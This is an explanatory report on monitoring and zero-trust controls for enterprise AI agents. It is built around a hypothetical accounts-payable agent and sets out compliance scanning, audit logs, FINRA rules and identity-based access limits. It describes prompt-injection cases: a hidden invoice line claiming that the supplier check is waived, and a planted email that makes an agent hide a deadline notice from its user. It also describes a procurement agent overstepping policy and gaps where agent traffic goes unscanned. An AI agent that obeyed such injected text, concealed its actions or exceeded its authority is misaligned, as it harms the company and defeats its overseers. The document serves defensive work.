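# Monitoring and zero-trust controls for AI agents in companies: what they can and cannot verify

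## AI agents in companies and what it means to verify them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as sending email or changing records, in pursuit of a goal. Unlike a chatbot's answer, which has no effect until a person acts on it, an agent's output can move money before anyone has read it. Companies supervise their agents largely with tools they already owned: user accounts, permission settings, audit logs (records of who or what took each action, and when), and programs that scan staff messages. Engineers built these tools for employees and ordinary software, and agents don't fully fit either category.

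The Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Some system designs already go well beyond that advice. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists accounts-payable agents that extract data from invoices, look for duplicates, compare invoices with purchase orders and contracts, and make the payments.

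### How an agent works

Suppose a company runs an accounts-payable agent. It reads emails from suppliers, checks the attached invoices, and pays approved suppliers up to 5,000 euros. Anything larger goes to a clerk.

The agent has several parts. A language model produces text, and standing instructions from the finance department describe the job and its limits. A memory holds notes from earlier work, for instance that one supplier always bills in two instalments. The agent can also call separate programs, known as tools, to search the mailbox, look up purchase orders, consult the list of approved suppliers and submit payments. Its credentials are the digital keys it needs to access the mail server and the payment system.

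A run begins when an email arrives. The software around the model, called the harness, combines the instructions, the relevant memory, descriptions of the tools and the email into one text and passes it to the model. The model returns more text, which is sometimes a tool call, a structured request to another program to read data or carry out an action. The harness then runs the call, adds the result to the text and passes everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a closing message instead of another call, such as a note to the clerk that the agent has paid an invoice for 4,200 euros.

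The model requests the payment, but only the harness contacts the bank, using credentials that the company has supplied. Another program can therefore refuse the request before the harness carries it out, and most of the controls in use today act at that point.

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' errors to their sources, gives a worked example in which a user asks an agent to validate a $45,000 consulting invoice. The agent looks up the company's payment procedure, which prescribes four ordinary bookkeeping checks for invoices under $50,000: confirm that the vendor is on the approved list, match the purchase order, receipt and invoice against each other, check the contract, and confirm the budget.

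Often a company splits such a job among several agents, so that one extracts the figures, another validates them and another pays. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency describes a layer of software that routes each input to cooperating agents, whose actions either go through or wait in a queue for approval. Some systems also create sub-agents for part of a task. Each handover involves delegation, which means passing limited authority from a person to an agent or between agents, and makes mistakes harder to trace. The Australian Signals Directorate gives an example in which several agents jointly approve a payment in error. Each agent worked within a narrow scope, the logs are fragmented, and nobody can easily determine which component or design choice was at fault.

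### Prompt injection

The payables agent reads mail from outsiders, which exposes it to prompt injection, in which text placed in material an agent reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. For example, an invoice might contain a line in white type on a white background, invisible to a clerk, stating that the finance director has waived the supplier check and that payment must go out today to the account below. This differs from a forged invoice, which deceives the agent with false data, much as it would deceive a clerk, but does not change the agent's instructions.

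The weakness lies in how language models work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a web visitor types database commands into a form. Programmers can defeat that attack because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the finance department's instructions and the stranger's email. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem, and endorses a design rule: when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to what that party would have. Taken literally, the rule would stop the payables agent from paying anyone during a run in which it reads a supplier's email, since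 no supplier has access to the company's payment system.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of those models now have successors, and the contestants had advantages that a real attacker would lack, because they saw the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. In *INFUSE*, a newer benchmark published in October 2026, attacks on agents without added defences succeeded in 15.4% of runs according to a rule-based check and 19.6% according to a language model judge.

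Even the lowest of these rates matters to a company that accepts email from anyone, because an attacker can send many emails at almost no cost. If each email had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it shows why security engineers don't consider a low success rate per attempt to be enough protection.

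### Two inherited toolkits

Many of the controls that companies now apply to agents come from zero trust, a security design that trusts no request just because of where it comes from and checks each one against identity, permission and context. Corporate networks used to rely on a strong perimeter, and anyone who got inside could reach most things. In *No More Chewy Centers*, a report for the research firm Forrester, Kindervag (2010) argued that companies should not rely on the perimeter, and cited cases of abuse by insiders. A help-desk worker at a credit-software company sold access to a criminal ring, which kept downloading credit reports for about two years after the worker had left. An employee in Atlanta with legitimate access to payroll added more than a dozen former colleagues back to it and collected their wages, about $300,000 over three years.

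*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to earlier work at the US Department of Defense and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the case against trusting a request because of its network location. The paper, better known as SP 800-207, is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reference document on zero trust.

Microsoft now states three zero-trust principles: verify explicitly, use least privilege access, and assume breach. For the payables agent, verifying explicitly means that the payment system checks every request, including those from inside the company. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task requires, so the agent can read the supplier mailbox but not the personnel files. Assuming breach means designing the system as if some part of it, including the agent, were already compromised.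 Kindervag's original three concepts did not include this principle; the third was to inspect and log all traffic. By 2020, Rose and colleagues assumed that an attacker was already inside the network.

SP 800-207 also describes the components that check requests. A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision. When the payables agent asks to pay 4,200 euros, the request first goes to the enforcement point, which stands in front of the payment system and should be the only way in. The enforcement point forwards the request to the decision point, which consists of a policy engine and a policy administrator. The policy engine evaluates the request using company rules and other data, such as reports of current threats, then approves or denies it and logs the decision. The policy administrator opens or shuts the connection accordingly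 and issues any temporary credential the session needs. The enforcement point then monitors the connection and eventually ends it.

Rose and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has limits. They compare it to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint may move freely around the gates, and a checkpoint cannot apply rules beyond its location. They also concede that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach.

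Agents also strain the design because SP 800-207 grants access session by session, and a single session of the payables agent might contain forty payments. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an attacker can exploit a permission checked only at start-up, and calls for a decision at each action. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls for the same scrutiny of every tool call and every message between models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes the change as one from access control, which governs what data a program may see, to action control, which governs what it may do at the moment it does it.

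The second toolkit came from finance. Regulators have long held brokerage firms responsible for what their staff write to clients. In the United States, Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry's self-regulatory body, requires firms to review correspondence and internal communications about their securities business, and federal rules require them to keep copies. Large firms could not read every message, so they bought software that searched for suspect words and passed matches to a supervisor. The general practice, called communication compliance, is to scan messages automatically against an organisation's conduct rules and send matches to human reviewers. Vendors now extend it to what people write to AI systems and what the systems write back.

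### Six claims an overseer may want verified

A company that says it has "verified" its agent could mean several things. Suppose its payables agent pays an approved supplier 4,200 euros, but into a bank account that first appeared in an email that morning. An overseer might ask which agent acted, what it was allowed to do, what it did, what it said, why it did it, and whether the result was right. Each answer is a separate claim, and good evidence for one can be useless for another.

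To show which agent acted, the company needs an agent identity and the sign-in records for it. An agent identity is a credential and directory entry that belong to one agent and to no person or other program. If the agent uses a clerk's login instead, the payment system will record the clerk. Even an agent's own credential shows only that something held the key, which could have been stolen. Attestation, which is cryptographic evidence that a particular piece of software is running in a particular configuration, would be stronger. Records often fall well short of it. Kainan and Hershman (2026), writing for the software vendor JFrog, propose a standard record of agents' work in *Agentic process evidence*. Their format requires the name and version of the harness but makes the agent's identifier and the model optional.

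The rules in force at the time determine what the agent was allowed to do. The company can establish them from the permissions granted, the version of the policy, the decision point's log, and any delegation from a person. If the 5,000-euro ceiling exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, and the agent's credential would let a payment of 50,000 euros through, the company has told the agent about the limit but has not enforced it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists what an institution would need to support a payment by an agent, including evidence of the mandate, the budget, the counterparty and the policy, and finds that no common standard for such evidence has emerged.

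The best evidence of what the agent did comes from the system that received the action. The bank's statement shows that 4,200 euros left and which account received it. The harness's log of tool calls and results adds the steps before the payment, such as whether the agent ever opened the purchase order. As Kainan and Hershman point out, a valid digital signature on a record like this log shows that a known signer produced it and that nobody has altered it since, but it cannot show that the record is complete or that its contents are true.

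Stored emails, chat messages and the closing note to the clerk show what the agent said. They are easy to collect, but also easy to mistake for evidence of what it did. In most scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the attacker had to trigger a harmful action and keep it out of the agent's final reply. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted marketing message makes the agent mark a critical deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives an ordinary-looking digest, and a reviewer who read only the messages would have passed the run.

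Why the agent acted is the hardest of the six to support. The relevant evidence is the model's input (instructions, memory, the email and tool results) and any intermediate reasoning it wrote down, though that reasoning is also model output and may not reflect what caused the action. Sometimes the input is enough. In its invoice case, *TRACE* finds the root cause in the procedure the agent had looked up, a problem the agent could not detect itself. An investigator could also rerun the task without the suspicious email and check whether the agent still makes the payment. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical, so the investigator would need many runs with the email and many without.

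Whether the result was right depends on facts outside the agent, such as whether the goods arrived or whether the supplier owns the account. A delivery receipt, a signed contract or a call to the supplier on a number already on file can settle such questions, and logging cannot replace them. Software can help when the check compares two recorded fields, such as the invoice total and the purchase order total. It is much less useful when someone has to judge whether a consultant's work matched the contract's written description.

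People disagree about which of these claims a company should pursue first, and there are three views of oversight. The first is that companies should supervise agents through their messages, much as regulated firms supervise staff. The second is that they should control each agent's identity and access. The third is that they should assume some agents will fail and focus on limiting the damage. Four disputed questions apply to all three: whether logs and blocking rules work as reported, whether anyone can tell permitted activity from misconduct, whether human review amounts to oversight, and whether a check stays valid as the agent changes.

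## The case for supervising agents through their messages

Companies that supervise agents through their messages treat an agent much like a new clerk. They add it to the list of staff whose messages the compliance department scans, make a manager responsible for it, and keep its messages as long as everyone else's. Microsoft has built a good part of its agent products on this idea. It compares agents to human insiders who process data at machine speed in its plans for extending staff-monitoring software to them.

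The case rests partly on convenience. A large company often already owns the scanning software, employs reviewers who know its conduct rules, and has a procedure for referring a bad message to a lawyer. An administrator can add an agent with little work. Ranganathan (2025), in *Announcing New Microsoft Purview Capabilities to Protect GenAI Agents*, observes that many companies are creating agents faster than traditional oversight can keep up, and proposes extending existing controls to them through Purview, Microsoft's suite of compliance and data-security tools. Microsoft sells these tools, so it has a commercial interest in recommending them. Even so, a modest control that works this month may well prevent more harm than a better one that takes two years to build.

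A stronger argument is that harm often passes through messages. A fraudster's instruction reaches the payables agent as an email, and a confidential contract can leave the company as an attachment. Permissions cannot prevent all of this, because much of the harm lies in the wording. A permission setting can control whether the agent may email suppliers, but a person or a program has to read an email to tell whether it promises payment terms that nobody agreed to or reveals what a competing supplier charges.

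Message supervision also makes a named person responsible for reviewing the agent's work. According to *Supervision*, from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a US brokerage firm's written procedures should identify the specific individuals responsible for each review. This matters because nobody can discipline an agent, so a person needs to be accountable for it. An auditor or a judge can also understand an email without training, which is hardly true of a log of tool calls.

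One weakness in the comparison with a clerk is that an agent may be less predictable. Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, writes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents lack tacit knowledge and may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. A supervisor who reads 20 of a clerk's emails learns something about the other 500, because people are fairly consistent, but an agent that has written 500 sensible emails may write a disastrous one because of a single planted sentence. Supporters can reply that software scans every message in its scope, so the company doesn't depend on a sample. This partly answers the objection, but the software only selects messages that people must still judge.

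### One email through the pipeline

Suppose the payables agent has paid 4,200 euros into the account that first appeared in an email that morning. It then emails the supplier to say that it has paid invoice 1187 into the new account, includes the full account number, and adds that the finance director has waived the supplier check. What happens to this email depends on choices the company made weeks earlier. Microsoft's communication compliance tool shows the usual sequence.

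The software first has to capture the message. Arroyave, who has worked with such systems, calls capture the foundation of supervision in *Comment on Regulatory Notice 26-14*, a letter to FINRA, because nobody can review a message that the firm never collected. In Microsoft's system, an administrator must place the agent within a policy's scope, because agents do not inherit coverage from broader policies by default (*Configure agent-specific risk detection controls*). If the administrator forgets, the email to the supplier goes out and no policy examines it. According to Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types*, the most common gap is the belief that existing policies automatically cover new agents, and an agent can run for months without coverage and without the system raising an alert.

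If the agent is in scope, the software classifies the text. It can do so in several ways, which fail differently.

A keyword rule searches for listed words or phrases. A company might list "waive", "off the books" and "delete this email". Such a rule costs little to run, and a compliance officer can explain why it fired. It would match the agent's email, which contains "waived", if the list also includes that form. It would also match "we never waive the supplier check", and it would miss "the director is happy for us to skip the usual steps".

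Sensitive-data patterns match the format of a piece of information. An international bank account number, for instance, has a two-letter country code, two check digits and up to 30 further characters. To check a possible match, the software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (from 10 for A to 35 for Z), and divides the result by 97. A genuine account number leaves a remainder of 1. A random string in the right format passes only about one time in 97, so false matches are fairly rare. But the test shows only that the email contains an account number, not whose account it is, and an honest payment confirmation might contain one too.

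A trained classifier is a statistical model that has learned from examples labelled by people, such as threatening and harmless messages. It gives each new text a score, and a score above a chosen threshold counts as a match. Classifiers can recognise paraphrases that no keyword list would include, but nobody can point to the word that caused a match, and performance depends on whether the examples resembled the company's own mail. For conversations with agents, Microsoft offers classifiers for targeted threats, profanity and harassment, along with content-safety classifiers that use large language models. A harassment classifier should correctly pass the agent's email to the supplier, because the email is polite. To catch it, the company would need a classifier trained on enough examples of people or agents evading payment controls.

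A policy combines such conditions, for example an account number and a word from the list in the same message. When a message meets them, the software adds a policy match to a queue of pending items. The administrator also sets a review percentage, the share of matching messages that the software picks at random for review. At 10%, the email to the supplier has a one-in-ten chance of being selected, even though it met every condition. Microsoft suggests removing all conditions and setting the percentage to 100% for a first look at how staff use its Copilot assistant, but it warns that in a large organisation this may produce enough copies to reach the storage limit.

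The reviewer needs both a suitable role in the system and a place on that policy's list of reviewers. In Microsoft's design for Copilot, as described in its 2024 instructions, a user's request and the assistant's response appear as separate items, and if only the response matches the policy, only the response enters the queue. The reviewer reads the flagged text in full and can tag, escalate, resolve or export the item. To judge the payables agent's email, though, the reviewer would also have to check the supplier's approved account, find the email from that morning, and perhaps ask the finance director about the waiver. A diligent reviewer with an hour to spare would probably uncover the fraud, but one with several hundred items waiting might see a polite confirmation of a routine payment and resolve it.

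Communication compliance examines messages without holding them back, so by the time anyone reviews the email, it has arrived and the money has moved. A quick review could still help the company contact the bank, and would stop the agent from paying next month's invoice into the same account.

According to Microsoft's *Communication compliance channels*, a communication compliance policy keeps its own copies of messages until someone deletes the policy, which deletes the copies too. The original email follows the company's ordinary retention rules, and if several rules cover it, the longest period applies. A lawyer who later searches for the email with eDiscovery, the tool for finding and preserving evidence in legal cases, must name the agent as a source. Otherwise, according to Microsoft's *Configure and verify compliance governance*, the agent's messages will not appear in the search,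 even though the audit log records them.

### Blocking messages and scoring behaviour

Two related tools fill some of the gaps. The first, data loss prevention (DLP), uses rules to detect sensitive data and block or record its use or transfer. It can use the same patterns as communication compliance, but it can block a message before it reaches the recipient. A DLP rule against sending full account numbers outside the company could stop the agent's email to the supplier.

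The payment would still stand, however, because the agent made it through a separate tool call. Blocking the message can also leave the agent with a false picture of what has happened, even when the rule works as intended. Microsoft says in its documentation for Agent 365, its product for managing agents, that the agent is unaware of the block, and it makes the agent's owner responsible for monitoring the policy and understanding its effect on later steps. A clerk whose email bounced would phone the supplier, but the payables agent might record in its memory that it has informed the supplier, wait for a confirmation that cannot come, and then tell the clerk that the supplier has stopped responding.

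Vendors built insider-risk tools to find employees who steal data or break security rules. The tools track behaviour over time and often combine signals that mean little on their own. An administrator starts with a template, adds the agent to the policy and sets the thresholds. Microsoft's *Insider risk management policy templates* explains that the template defines the risk indicators and the scoring model. The software scores the agent's activity against the chosen indicators only after a trigger event, such as a transfer of data out of the company. Microsoft's dashboard lists every agent active in the past 30 days, with the highest risk levels first.

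The payables agent might normally open 40 invoices a day, then one night open 3,000 supplier contracts and send an archive of them to a private address. Each step might pass a keyword rule. A scoring system is much more likely to flag this activity because it can combine the unusual volume with the transfer.

The 4,200-euro payment is harder to detect. It is one payment of ordinary size to an approved supplier, and the fraud can succeed without any data leaving the company, so there would be no exfiltration to trigger the scoring. Microsoft also offers a template for risky use of AI, which looks for prompt injection attacks and for sensitive information in prompts and responses. It might flag the supplier's email if the email contained a hidden instruction, but if the email only lied about the bank account, there would be no injected instruction to detect.

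Insider-risk scoring of agents is also quite new. Microsoft (2025) announced a preview for December 2025, with a policy for risky agents that starts automatically for agents built in Copilot Studio and Foundry, two of its development products. General release was delayed, and Microsoft (2026) scheduled it for mid-June to the end of July 2026. Administrators still have to add Agent 365 agents to a policy by name, or the dashboard will have no insider-risk data for assigning those agents a risk level.

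### What Microsoft's documentation covers

Agent 365 is a useful test of the message-based view because Microsoft designed it to let administrators handle an agent as they would a user. Microsoft says the product's data-security and compliance protections entered preview in December 2025 and became generally available in May 2026. The table is based on Microsoft's June 2026 documentation.

| Tool | What it covers for an Agent 365 agent | On by default? |
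|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Agent to human, human to agent, agent to tool, agent to agent | Yes |
| Data classification | Sensitive information in prompts and responses | Yes |
| Communication compliance | Teams messages and email between agents and people | No |
| Data loss prevention | Teams, email, OneDrive and SharePoint, between agents and people | No |
| eDiscovery | Interactions between agents and people | No |
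| Retention | Teams, email, OneDrive and SharePoint, between agents and people | No |
| Insider-risk scoring | Risky activity, with built-in triggers such as data exfiltration | No |

The audit log has by far the widest coverage. It records all four kinds of interaction, whereas communication compliance scans only messages between an agent and a person, and only in Teams and email. It scans the payables agent's email to the supplier, but not the agent's request to the payment system. If the company has split the job among several agents, the scan will also miss the message in which one agent passes the new account number to the next, though that message should appear in the audit log.

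When a clerk asks a colleague to release a payment, the request is usually an email or chat message that the scanner can examine, but when one agent asks another, the request is agent-to-agent traffic, which it can't. As a company hands more of its office work to agents, communication compliance can therefore examine a smaller share of that work. An investigator can still search the audit log, but only after someone suspects a problem and knows roughly where to look.

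Microsoft's marketing and its documentation also differ on sensitivity labels. These are markers such as "Confidential" that a company attaches to a file, and they can also encrypt it. Borges (2026) writes for Microsoft in *Microsoft Purview securing data and enabling apps and agents* that agents "inherit and honor" the labels. Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026), a reposted Microsoft list dated August 13, repeats the phrase. According to Microsoft's documentation, however, content that an Agent 365 agent creates does not inherit the labels of its sources, so the software does not automatically label or encrypt it.

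Both can be true if Borges means how agents read files. According to the documentation, people must explicitly share a file with an agent, and if the file's label encrypts it, the label must also grant that agent the right to view the file and extract its text. A label that gives access to everyone in the organisation is not enough. But when the agent summarises a confidential contract, the summary carries no label. A DLP rule that looks for the "Confidential" label could not catch the summary, though a rule that searches for account numbers still could if the summary contains one.

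The gap is particular to this product. According to Microsoft's documentation, new Word and PowerPoint content created by agents built in Copilot Studio inherits the highest-priority label among its sources. Microsoft's Channel Agent, which works inside Teams channels, also passes labels on but has no insider-risk scoring. Microsoft warns that it could summarise an encrypted file for an authorised user even though other people in the channel have no permission to open the file. Purview support can therefore differ considerably between two Microsoft agents.

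The differences grow when the agent comes from another vendor. Microsoft's coverage matrix includes agents from OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and Anthropic's Claude Enterprise. For ChatGPT Enterprise, Purview offers auditing, eDiscovery, retention, data classification and insider-risk scoring, but neither DLP nor sensitivity labels. For Claude Enterprise, it offers auditing and an overview of data risks, but none of the tools that protect information or manage compliance. Microsoft advises customers to control Claude through its cloud-security product or at the network instead. The matrix covers only Microsoft's tools, not the records that OpenAI or Anthropic supply themselves. But Microsoft's coverage is what matters to a company that wants one compliance department to supervise all its agents in the same way.

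Microsoft's own pages are inconsistent about whether communication compliance covers Foundry agents. The matrix omits it from its entry for those agents, but Microsoft's set-up instructions name a policy location that covers them, and Ranganathan had announced the feature in November 2025. A company could test this for its own agents by having one send a harmless message that should match a policy, then checking whether the message appears in the queue.

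### What US brokerage rules require

Most companies scan messages by choice, but the law requires US brokerage firms to supervise theirs, and their regulators have started to apply these duties to AI. The duties are older than the current rulebook. *Release No. 34-69902*, a notice from the Securities and Exchange Commission, traces FINRA's Rule 3110 mainly to supervision rules of FINRA's predecessor and the New York Stock Exchange.

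FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a registered principal, a supervisor with a regulatory qualification, to review correspondence and internal communications, and requires written evidence of the reviews. A firm need not review all correspondence before it goes out, but if it doesn't, it must train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and use surveillance and follow-up to make sure that people comply, according to Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 3110.06*. The principal may delegate some of the work to unregistered people but remains responsible for it, as Smarsh's *FINRA Rule 3110.08* explains.

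Parts of this carry over easily to agents. Surveillance works on an agent's emails as it does on a broker's, and the principal's responsibility does not depend on who drafted them. Training carries over less well. A broker who has taken a course on the firm's procedures can apply it to situations the course never mentioned, and can lose a licence for ignoring it. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a change to its instructions, and the firm has to test whether the change had the intended effect.

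The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires brokerage firms to keep the business communications they send and receive for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*, notes that a chatbot's outputs may count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their audience and distribution, and that each requires appropriate review and retention.

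FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) classifies communications by their audience. Written material that reaches more than 25 retail customers within 30 days is a retail communication, and material for 25 or fewer is correspondence. Institutional communications go only to institutional investors. The firm is responsible for the content of all three, whether a person or an AI system produced it, and the content must be fair, balanced and not misleading. As the notice describes the rule, a principal must approve a retail communication before its first use unless an exception applies, such as the one for communications that neither make a recommendation nor promote a product or service.

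An agent can cross the line between correspondence and retail communication without anyone noticing. Suppose a broker's agent sends a short explanation of a fund to customers who ask about it. As long as no more than 25 customers receive it within a month, the explanation is correspondence, and the firm may supervise it flexibly. If the agent sends the same text to a 26th customer within that month, and the text promotes the fund, the firm has issued a retail communication that a principal should have approved in advance. FINRA acknowledges that the rule is hard to apply to AI-generated material, and that speed and volume make it harder.

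In July 2026 FINRA therefore proposed to drop universal pre-approval and let each firm decide which communications need it, based on risk. Firms would weigh factors such as how complex the product is, whether the communication contains a recommendation, how it is distributed and how experienced its preparer is. They would also have to keep evidence that they had followed their own procedures. Comments closed on September 11. FINRA accepts that generative AI tools can be part of a firm's supervisory system, provided the firm vets, tests and monitors them.

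The notice also gives a rare figure on how well advance approval works. Between 2023 and 2025, firms filed 1,315 communications containing fund performance rankings or comparisons they had created themselves. FINRA requires a principal to approve such material before filing, yet 176 of the filings, about 13%, did not comply with its standards, a rate it considers relatively low. The figure covers one narrow category and does not directly concern agents, but it gives an idea of what message review achieves under good conditions, with qualified reviewers, written standards and time to read.

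FINRA's advice specific to agents is looser than these rules. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, suggests that firms consider storing logs of prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model they used and when, and having people check the results. It adds that firms using agents may want to consider how to monitor the agents' access to systems, track their actions and restrict what they can do. Ruppert states that FINRA's later observations on agents create no new legal requirements. The binding duties therefore concern communications and supervision in general, and each firm must work out how they apply to an agent's tool calls.

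The law firm Snell & Wilmer argues in *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* that the burden on firms is moving from reviewing content to governing automated conduct. FINRA's next annual report is consistent with this view. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that a quarter of member firms have now told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's suggested safeguards for agents include detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down, but also narrow access to systems and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. A brokerage firm that followed this advice could let an agent read invoices and draft emails to suppliers, but could not let it pay them.

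## The case for controlling each agent's identity and access

Supporters of identity and access control argue that a company should put most of its effort into limiting what each agent can reach. FINRA's suggestion that firms keep agents out of payment systems is one such limit, and it works regardless of what the agent writes or what anyone writes to it. Supporters reason that nobody can reliably predict what a language model will do with the next email, but an engineer can find out exactly which systems accept the agent's credential and check by trying a forbidden request.

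The case for these controls is strongest against prompt injection. An attacker who keeps sending emails will probably fool the model eventually. But if the payment system refuses any bank account that isn't already on the supplier's record, the fraudulent payment fails even when the model is fooled. The company doesn't need to know why the email fooled the model. The check also happens before the money moves, and it covers requests from agents to tools, which communication compliance does not scan.

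Access limits work only if the permissions are right and the agent has no other way to get access. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agents and identity, warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit vulnerabilities or find orphaned credentials, which still work but which nobody manages. A company that relies on access limits has to find those credentials before its agents do.

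### From registration to revocation

Controlling an agent starts with registering it in a directory and naming a person responsible for it. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that skips this step. A team in a hurry gives a procurement agent an existing service account (an account for a program rather than a person) with broad purchasing permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has bought items outside company policy, renewed contracts at outdated prices and made changes to suppliers' bank details that the finance system approved automatically. None of this requires a sophisticated attacker. The agent has no named sponsor, and the evidence consists of chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs.

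For the payables agent, the directory entry might name the head of accounts payable as owner, state the agent's purpose and set a review date. What else it should contain is not settled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks which details are essential to an agent's identity and whether they should stay fixed or change with the task.

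The company then issues the agent an identity that other systems can check. A common form is an X.509 certificate, which websites also use to prove who runs them. It ties a name to a public key and carries the signature of an issuer that other systems trust. The agent's software holds the matching private key. When the agent connects to the payment system, each side presents its certificate and proves that it holds its own private key without revealing it.

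Issuing certificates by hand would be impractical for agents that run for only a few minutes. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for automatically giving cryptographic identities to running programs. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks facts about a program, such as where it is running, before issuing the identity (a form of attestation). Many companies instead give an agent an API key, a long password for a program. NIST points out that such a key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who has it can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

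When a clerk delegates invoice 1187 to the agent, the agent should act for the clerk without being able to impersonate them. OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting limited access without sharing a password, supports this through an extension called token exchange. A token is a small signed file that a program sends with its requests. The clerk signs in and receives a token. The agent sends that token and proof of its own identity to the company's authorisation server, and asks for a new token that works only at the payment system. The server checks both identities and whether this agent may act for this clerk. If the checks pass, it returns a token that names the clerk as the subject and the agent as the actor, so the payment system can record both.

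A shared password would erase that distinction. NIST considers credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts, but notes that people now commonly share their credentials with agents. It is especially critical of agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's account, because they can impersonate the employee and use all of the employee's access.

A valid token should not be enough to authorise every later request. At each tool call, the enforcement point sends the decision point the agent's identity, the clerk it is acting for, the action, the supplier and the amount. AuthZEN, a specification that NIST cites, standardises this exchange, so one policy engine can serve the mailbox, the purchase-order system and the bank connection. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry document, recommends a short-lived, unique identity for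 each agent and a fresh check at each critical operation.

An access decision can only be as precise as the permission it relies on. Ordinary OAuth tokens carry broad labels called scopes, and a scope such as "make payments" doesn't specify an amount or a payee. Rich Authorization Requests, a later extension to OAuth, lets a program request a much narrower permission, such as one payment of up to 4,200 euros to a particular account.

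Credentials should also expire quickly. If a thief copies a one-year key at a random moment in its life, it will work for another six months on average, while a ten-minute token will work for another five minutes. Engineers can also use a method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession to tie the token to the agent's private key, so that a thief who has copied only the token cannot use it.

Even with a ten-minute token, an agent that made a 5,000-euro payment every 15 seconds would send out 200,000 euros before the token expired. A short lifetime also does little against prompt injection, because the attacker hasn't stolen the token. The agent itself is making the payments, and it can ask for a new token when the old one expires.

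Conditional access is meant to catch some of these cases by making the decision depend on current risk. When an employee signs in from an unfamiliar country, many companies ask for a second proof of identity. An agent can't confirm a code on a phone, so the policy has to refuse the request, reduce the agent's permissions or hold the action for a person to review. The payables agent might lose its right to pay if it starts running on an unfamiliar machine, or if it makes 40 payments in an hour when it usually makes 40 in a day. The company has to choose the threshold, and a low one will stop the agent on the last day of the month, when every supplier sends an invoice.

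Finally, the owner must be able to revoke the identity. Disabling the directory entry stops the agent from getting new tokens, but systems that check tokens without contacting the issuer will accept old ones until they expire, so cutting off access can take as long as a token's lifetime. The company must also remove the agent's accounts in other systems. Booth and colleagues list the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) standard as a possible way to create, update and revoke agent identities across systems.

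### What the agent may do for one invoice

Three sets of permissions apply when the agent acts for the clerk. *U* is what the user may do, *G* is what the company allows the agent to do for anyone, and *T* is what the current task requires. The agent's effective authority, *A*, should contain only what appears in all three:

*A* = *U* ∩ *G* ∩ *T*

The symbol ∩ means intersection, the part that sets have in common. For a spending limit, the intersection is the lowest of the three numbers. Suppose a clerk with a limit of 20,000 euros gives the agent invoice 1187, for 4,200 euros.

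| Action | Clerk (*U*) | Agent (*G*) | Invoice 1187 (*T*) | Effective authority (*A*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read purchase orders | All | All | The matching order | The matching order |
| Read contracts | Own department's suppliers | All suppliers | This supplier | This supplier, if it belongs to the clerk's department |
| Pay approved suppliers | Up to 20,000 euros | Up to 5,000 euros | Up to 4,200 euros, to the account on file | Up to 4,200 euros, to the account on file |
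| Change bank details | Yes | No | No | No |

Each set prevents a different problem. Without *U*, a clerk could use the agent to read another department's contracts. Without *G*, the company's 5,000-euro ceiling for the agent would not apply, so the agent could pay a 15,000-euro invoice for this clerk, whose own limit is 20,000 euros. Without *T*, the agent could pay any approved supplier up to 5,000 euros while working on this one invoice.

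*T* also stops the fraud that got past the message scanner. The payment system refuses the transfer because the account in that morning's email doesn't match the one on file, so no program has to judge whether the email is fraudulent. If the supplier has changed banks, the refusal delays a legitimate payment until a person has phoned to check.

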